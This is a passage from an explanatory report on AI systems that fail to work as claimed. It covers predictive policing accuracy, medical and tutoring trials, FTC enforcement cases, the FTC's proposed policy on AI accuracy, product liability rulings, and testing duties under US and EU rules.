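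The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield from February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the right type in the right place during the right police shift.

The reporters could run this test only because Plainfield's police had ignored the software. Geolitica held that patrolling a predicted location deters crime, so if officers had followed the predictions, a predicted crime that didn't occur may have been prevented by the patrol. Of the 38 police departments the reporters asked, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records to show whether officers had followed the predictions. Its officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said those visits were coincidences.

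The half a percent success rate sounds worse than it is because the software made far more predictions than there were crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that Geolitica issued 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, or about one a day. Even if every crime had matched a prediction, only about 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been right (or slightly more, since predictions could overlap). A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent.

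Whether 10 percent is good depends on the alternative. The Markup concludes that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but doesn't calculate how well random locations would have done. It also has no predictions from Plainfield's own officers, which would be a more useful comparison. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another former customer, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience, without the software.

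Some of the failed predictions may also have matched crimes that nobody reported. A 2019 government report found that only 41 percent of victims of violent crime had told the police.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings, and it was already preparing to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code. Plainfield's contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. The police hardly used the predictions, if at all, so the city would have gained almost nothing even if they had been accurate.

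### From accuracy to benefit

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or cases, is further from actual use than any of these tests. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people. According to Raji and colleagues, the software no longer matched people when outside researchers compared its translations with those of human experts or judged whole documents rather than single sentences. Real progress on a benchmark may not carry over to the work users need done.

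A system can be accurate on real cases without benefiting anyone. For example, an alert for a patient who is already on antibiotics is accurate but changes nothing. Researchers can test for a benefit by assigning the system to some people at random and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest. For a long time, few did this. Raji and colleagues cite a review of studies that compared image-reading AI with clinicians, which found 10 randomized trials and 81 studies of other kinds. Half of the 81 compared the AI with four or fewer experts.

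Some systems have now passed much larger trials. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

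The trial also counted cancers found between screenings, a measure closer to what patients care about. These were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two results are related as follows, assuming equal group sizes and the usual screening definition of sensitivity (cancers found at screening, divided by the total of those and the cancers that appear before the next screening).

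- For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found about 74 at screening, and 26 appeared later.
- In the AI group they found about 95 at screening, and 23 appeared later.

Radiologists using AI found about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about 3 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. The other 18 or so may be cancers that the AI helped to catch years early, which could save lives, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. The trial shows that the AI helps radiologists detect cancers and saves labour. It is good but incomplete evidence that the AI improves women's health.

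### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave conflicting results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reports that eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone. Stronger pupils gained the most.

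Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, report a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas the American trial measured the effect of giving students access to an AI tutor. This may matter a great deal, since a student alone with a tutor can use it to avoid the effort that learning takes. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the tutor and the measure of success (test scores in one and course grades in the other), so we can't tell from these two results why the outcomes differed. Google DeepMind was also testing a Google product.

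In a third trial, students seldom used the AI tutor they were given. *One Click Away* (August 2026), by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Like Plainfield's police, the students could not benefit from a product they didn't use, even if it would have scored well on a benchmark of good teaching.

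### Who chooses what to test

The passes and failures can't simply be added up to give a failure rate for AI. The closest thing to such a count covers one company. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) gathered 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the results for each tool and compared them with Epic's own.

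The first sepsis model scored 0.65, well below the range Epic claimed. A tool that estimates which patients are near the end of life scored 0.76, against Epic's claim of 0.89. A tool that warns of sudden deterioration scored 0.79 against 0.80, so Epic's claim for it was sound. Patel and colleagues also count the tool that predicts readmission to hospital as falling short, at 0.70 against 0.73. That finding is less certain, because some of the tests used unusual groups such as cancer patients. At three hospitals connected with Duke University, the readmission tool scored between 0.72 and 0.76.

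Even this review includes only tools that somebody had a reason to test. The ACLU was campaigning against police use of face recognition when it tested Rekognition, and The Markup had already investigated Geolitica for bias. Developers have the opposite motive, to run and publish trials of products they expect to succeed. An unbiased estimate of the failure rate would require a random sample of all systems in use, including those that no journalist, campaigner or developer has a reason to examine.

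## Legal and policy records: what regulators and courts have done

Raji and colleagues argue that existing law can deal with AI more easily when critics focus on malfunction: "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." Discrimination by an algorithm raises hard questions about how the law applies, but agencies and courts have already handled many other products that failed.

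"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" surveys United States law, starting with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency with the broadest remit. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency act against deceptive and unfair practices. A deceptive practice is a materially misleading claim, and the FTC need not prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. The claim can be implicit, as when a design suggests a feature that the product lacks. The test for unfairness includes weighing injury against benefits, which is easy when the product has no benefits.

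| Legal route | Proof needed | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive practice | A materially misleading claim about a product | An order to stop, with fines for later violations |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The same |
| Product liability | A defect that made the product unsafe and injured someone | Compensation, even for people who did not buy the product |
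| Warranty | Goods unfit for their ordinary purpose, or for a purpose the seller knew about | Roughly the value of the sale |
| Fraud | A knowing misrepresentation that the victim relied on | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages or prosecution |
| Discrimination law | Unequal effects from a tool that does not predict what it should | Liability for the tool's user |
| Due process | An arbitrary government decision | A challenge to the decision |

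Courts recognized due process claims in two of the cases the paper discusses. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that Idaho's formula for Medicaid allowances was so unreliable that it violated due process. In July 2022, a month after the paper came out, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people whom MiDAS had accused could seek damages from the state. They had sued in 2015, so the ruling took about seven years.

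Raji and colleagues also list measures that organizations can take themselves. Companies could copy the aerospace industry's internal audits, in which engineers work out before release how a system might fail. Industries could agree on standards and certify products against them, and buyers could write performance requirements into their contracts. They call self-regulation "far from adequate" because of conflicts of interest, and note that companies rarely publish their internal audits' results. Purchasing requirements are probably the most promising of these measures, since the buyer wants to know whether the product works and can refuse to pay.

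### Official warnings about AI that does not work

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The first of its five principles was that people should be protected from "unsafe or ineffective systems". Alondra Nelson, who led the project, summed this up as saying that the systems people use should work. The White House warned that people were relying on technology where nobody had shown that it worked, and gave Epic's sepsis model as one example.

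The Blueprint asked developers to test systems before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and to accept that the results might lead them not to deploy. It also asked them to compare each system with the existing procedure and to treat human performance as the minimum standard. In Michigan that standard would have been low, because fraud findings that involved people were also often wrong.

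The chapter does not mention the 2022 paper in its account of the problem, so the match suggests agreement rather than influence. FTC staff gave a similar warning in a February 2023 guidance post, *Keep your AI claims in check*. They said that some products sold as AI might not work as advertised, and that a company could not simply blame an outside developer when something went wrong. The Blueprint was not binding, and the FTC post only explained existing law.

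### Three FTC cases

Workado advertised its tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text as 98 percent accurate. It said the tool was developed on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025), independent testing found an accuracy of 53 percent on general content, which is slightly better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

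The FTC approved the final order against Workado on August 28, 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, 2025). Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim.

The agency only had to compare the test result with the advertisement, not decide whether the detector worked in general. This is easier, but it means deception law treats a product as functional if it meets the vendor's claims, a definition that Raji and colleagues rejected. If Workado had sold the same software for academic essays only, or had promised very little, the FTC might have had no case.

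In the second case, Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They claimed that its AI picked up conversations from phones and other smart devices in real time, so that a business could advertise to nearby people who had just talked about what it sold. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. The firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and the lists did not match the areas that customers had paid for. Anyone who cited the sales pitch as proof that phones eavesdrop for advertisers was spreading criti-hype, which is criticism that assumes a product works as advertised.

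The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 to compensate Cox's customers, of which Cox owed $880,000. The FTC finalized the 20-year orders in August 2026, about two years after the service had wound down. Among other things, the firms must keep any evidence that contradicts their advertising claims (PPC Land, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, 2026).

PPC Land also reports that the firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which is common in settlements. Such a settlement shows what the agency alleged and what the company accepted to end the case, but no court has tested the evidence. A company may settle even a weak case against it because fighting would cost more. The Cox firms also had an unusual reason to settle, because proving that Active Listening worked would have been no defence. The FTC said that if it had worked, collecting voice data without proper consent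 would itself have broken the law.

The third case concerned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC accused the company of offering a service that could help users write false product reviews, and obtained a consent order in 2024, but set the order aside on December 22, 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC did so because it found that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agency said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

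The complaint against Rytr was that its tool wrote reviews too readily, not that it failed to work. So the FTC dropped a case about a working product while it kept pursuing products that did not work, roughly as Raji and colleagues would have predicted. But three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and a change of administration explains much of the reversal.

### People who never bought the product

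Deception cases mostly protect customers, but the people AI misjudges are often not customers, and the buyer may not mind the errors much. The paper's introduction describes Davone Jackson, whom the tenant screening company RealPage wrongly reported as having an arrest record. He lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. RealPage's customers were landlords, and a landlord with plenty of applicants loses little by turning away a good one.

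Tenant screening is a favourable case for enforcement because a specific law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, protects the people in the reports. It requires companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" in their reports, regardless of what they have promised their customers. In 2018 the FTC used the Act against RealPage over how the company matched applicants to criminal records, the National Law Review reported. The FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later obtained $15 million from TransUnion and a subsidiary over inaccurate eviction records.

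In July 2026 another screening company, RentGrow, agreed to pay $2.25 million. The FTC alleged that RentGrow's reports listed the same criminal or eviction case several times, which made applicants look like repeat offenders. It also alleged that RentGrow told some people it had informed the property manager of their successful dispute, when it had reported no change. The FTC did not call RentGrow's software AI, but that made no difference under this law.

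Without such a law, the FTC could try using its power over unfair practices. The ACLU (2026) points out that the agency has long interpreted "consumers" broadly enough to include workers evaluated by AI tools. But Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes from the Rytr reversal that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before it uses that power. Someone rejected because of a hidden score may have trouble providing that evidence.

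Discrimination law is another option. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs sued Workday, whose screening tools the employers used. In 2024, a federal court in California let his disparate impact claims proceed. Raji and colleagues expect such claims to be easier to win when the tool cannot predict good employees. The ruling doesn't test that, because it decided only that the claims could go ahead.

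### Is it deceptive to correct an AI model?

In December 2025, President Trump directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement the following July and took comments until the end of the month.

1. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful and accurate outputs.
2. A company that steers the outputs towards some other goal without telling them may be deceiving them.
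3. This is so even if the company is trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI law, which deals with automated decisions about people.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, so the federal law overrides it.

A company could avoid the problem with a disclosure, but the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the disclosure would have to make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of what users expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposal is about intentional steering. It does little about models that are merely wrong, which are left to cases like Workado's.

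Calling a correction a suppression of accuracy also depends on the functionality assumption, because it supposes that the output was accurate beforehand. Raji and colleagues criticised fairness researchers for making the same assumption. The ACLU's comment gives the counterexample of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men had looked for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, says that face recognition needs fine-tuning to work equally well on Black and white faces. In both examples, reducing the bias makes the product work better.

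The National Consumer Law Center (2026) goes further and says that testing and debiasing make systems "more accurate, not less". That is too general. If a model has good data and predicts the right thing, forcing its results to be equal across groups can make it somewhat less accurate. If the data or the target is bad, its measured accuracy means little. Only testing a model can show which case applies. The question therefore needs to be settled case by case, but the FTC has proposed a general answer.

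The National Consumer Law Center also disputes the FTC's first step, the claim that consumers trust AI. The FTC cited a report that 91 percent of users of one company's system did not check its facts. But that study could track only 11 of 24 relevant behaviours and would have missed any checking outside the conversation. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76 percent of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The poll doesn't settle the matter either, because people can rely on a tool they distrust.

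Other objections are legal. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that obeying a state law is not deception and that only Congress can override state AI laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which outputs are accurate enough. Some commenters are more sympathetic. The Cato Institute shares the FTC's worry about state laws but urges restraint, and *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) supports the parts of the proposal that rest on established deception law.

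The FTC's proposal puts accuracy in conflict with protection from discrimination. Raji and colleagues, whose preferred criterion was accuracy, did not foresee this use of it. They treated the two as mutually supportive, because a tool that does not predict anything useful is hard to defend against a discrimination claim.

### Can someone sue over defective software?

The paper states that defective software "has never led to a products liability verdict" and gives several reasons. Courts had not settled whether software counts as a product. Most of the harm software did was financial, which courts usually leave to contract law. No amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so it is hard to say how much testing a careful company should do. Raji and colleagues argue that this testing problem hardly matters for systems that fail at their basic job. They point to the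 "malfunction doctrine", which lets a court infer a defect when a product fails to do what it is plainly meant to do.

"Never" was probably too strong, at least for software inside machines. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness blamed the car's throttle software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver assistance system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The paper predicted fewer obstacles to liability when software is part of a physical product, so these verdicts are weak evidence of how courts would treat a chatbot or a scoring tool.

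*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict, but other plaintiffs can cite the ruling. The alleged defects, such as weak protection for minors, would count as missing safety features in the paper's taxonomy.

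The European Union's new Product Liability Directive establishes that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, much like the malfunction doctrine. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A European in Brian Russell's position could not use it to recover the money that a fraud detection system had cost him.

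### Who decides whether a system passes?

Lawsuits come after the harm, but a duty to test systems before use could prevent some of it. Governments have started to impose such duties, mainly on themselves. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The memorandum does not bind state agencies such as the one that ran MiDAS.

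The EU's AI Act covers private companies too. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits, must test them against metrics and thresholds the providers have defined in advance, and declare each system's accuracy in its instructions. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

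*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on how to check AI in public services. The AI Act lets providers choose the measure and the pass mark, and for many high-risk uses they also assess whether their own systems comply. In the UK, each public body decides for itself whether to use AI. One British framework suggests a pass mark of more than 80 percent acceptable outputs, but only as an illustration.

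Yorke also ran an experiment that shows how much these choices matter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, under eight reasonable setups. Its agreement with human coders was almost the same each time, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, yet about a quarter of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. When Yorke dropped the questions on which the setups disagreed, the accuracy of the default setup rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no label had changed. An organization could report the higher number without lying. (The experiment covers one task and one fairly old model, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.)

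The British documents seldom specify what happens when a system fails a check. They mention disciplinary action and lawsuits for breaches of particular duties, not for poor results, and they leave pausing a faulty tool to guidance. The AI Act is firmer, requiring an organization to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Yorke studied what the documents require, not what public bodies do, so some bodies may be stricter or laxer in practice than their rules.
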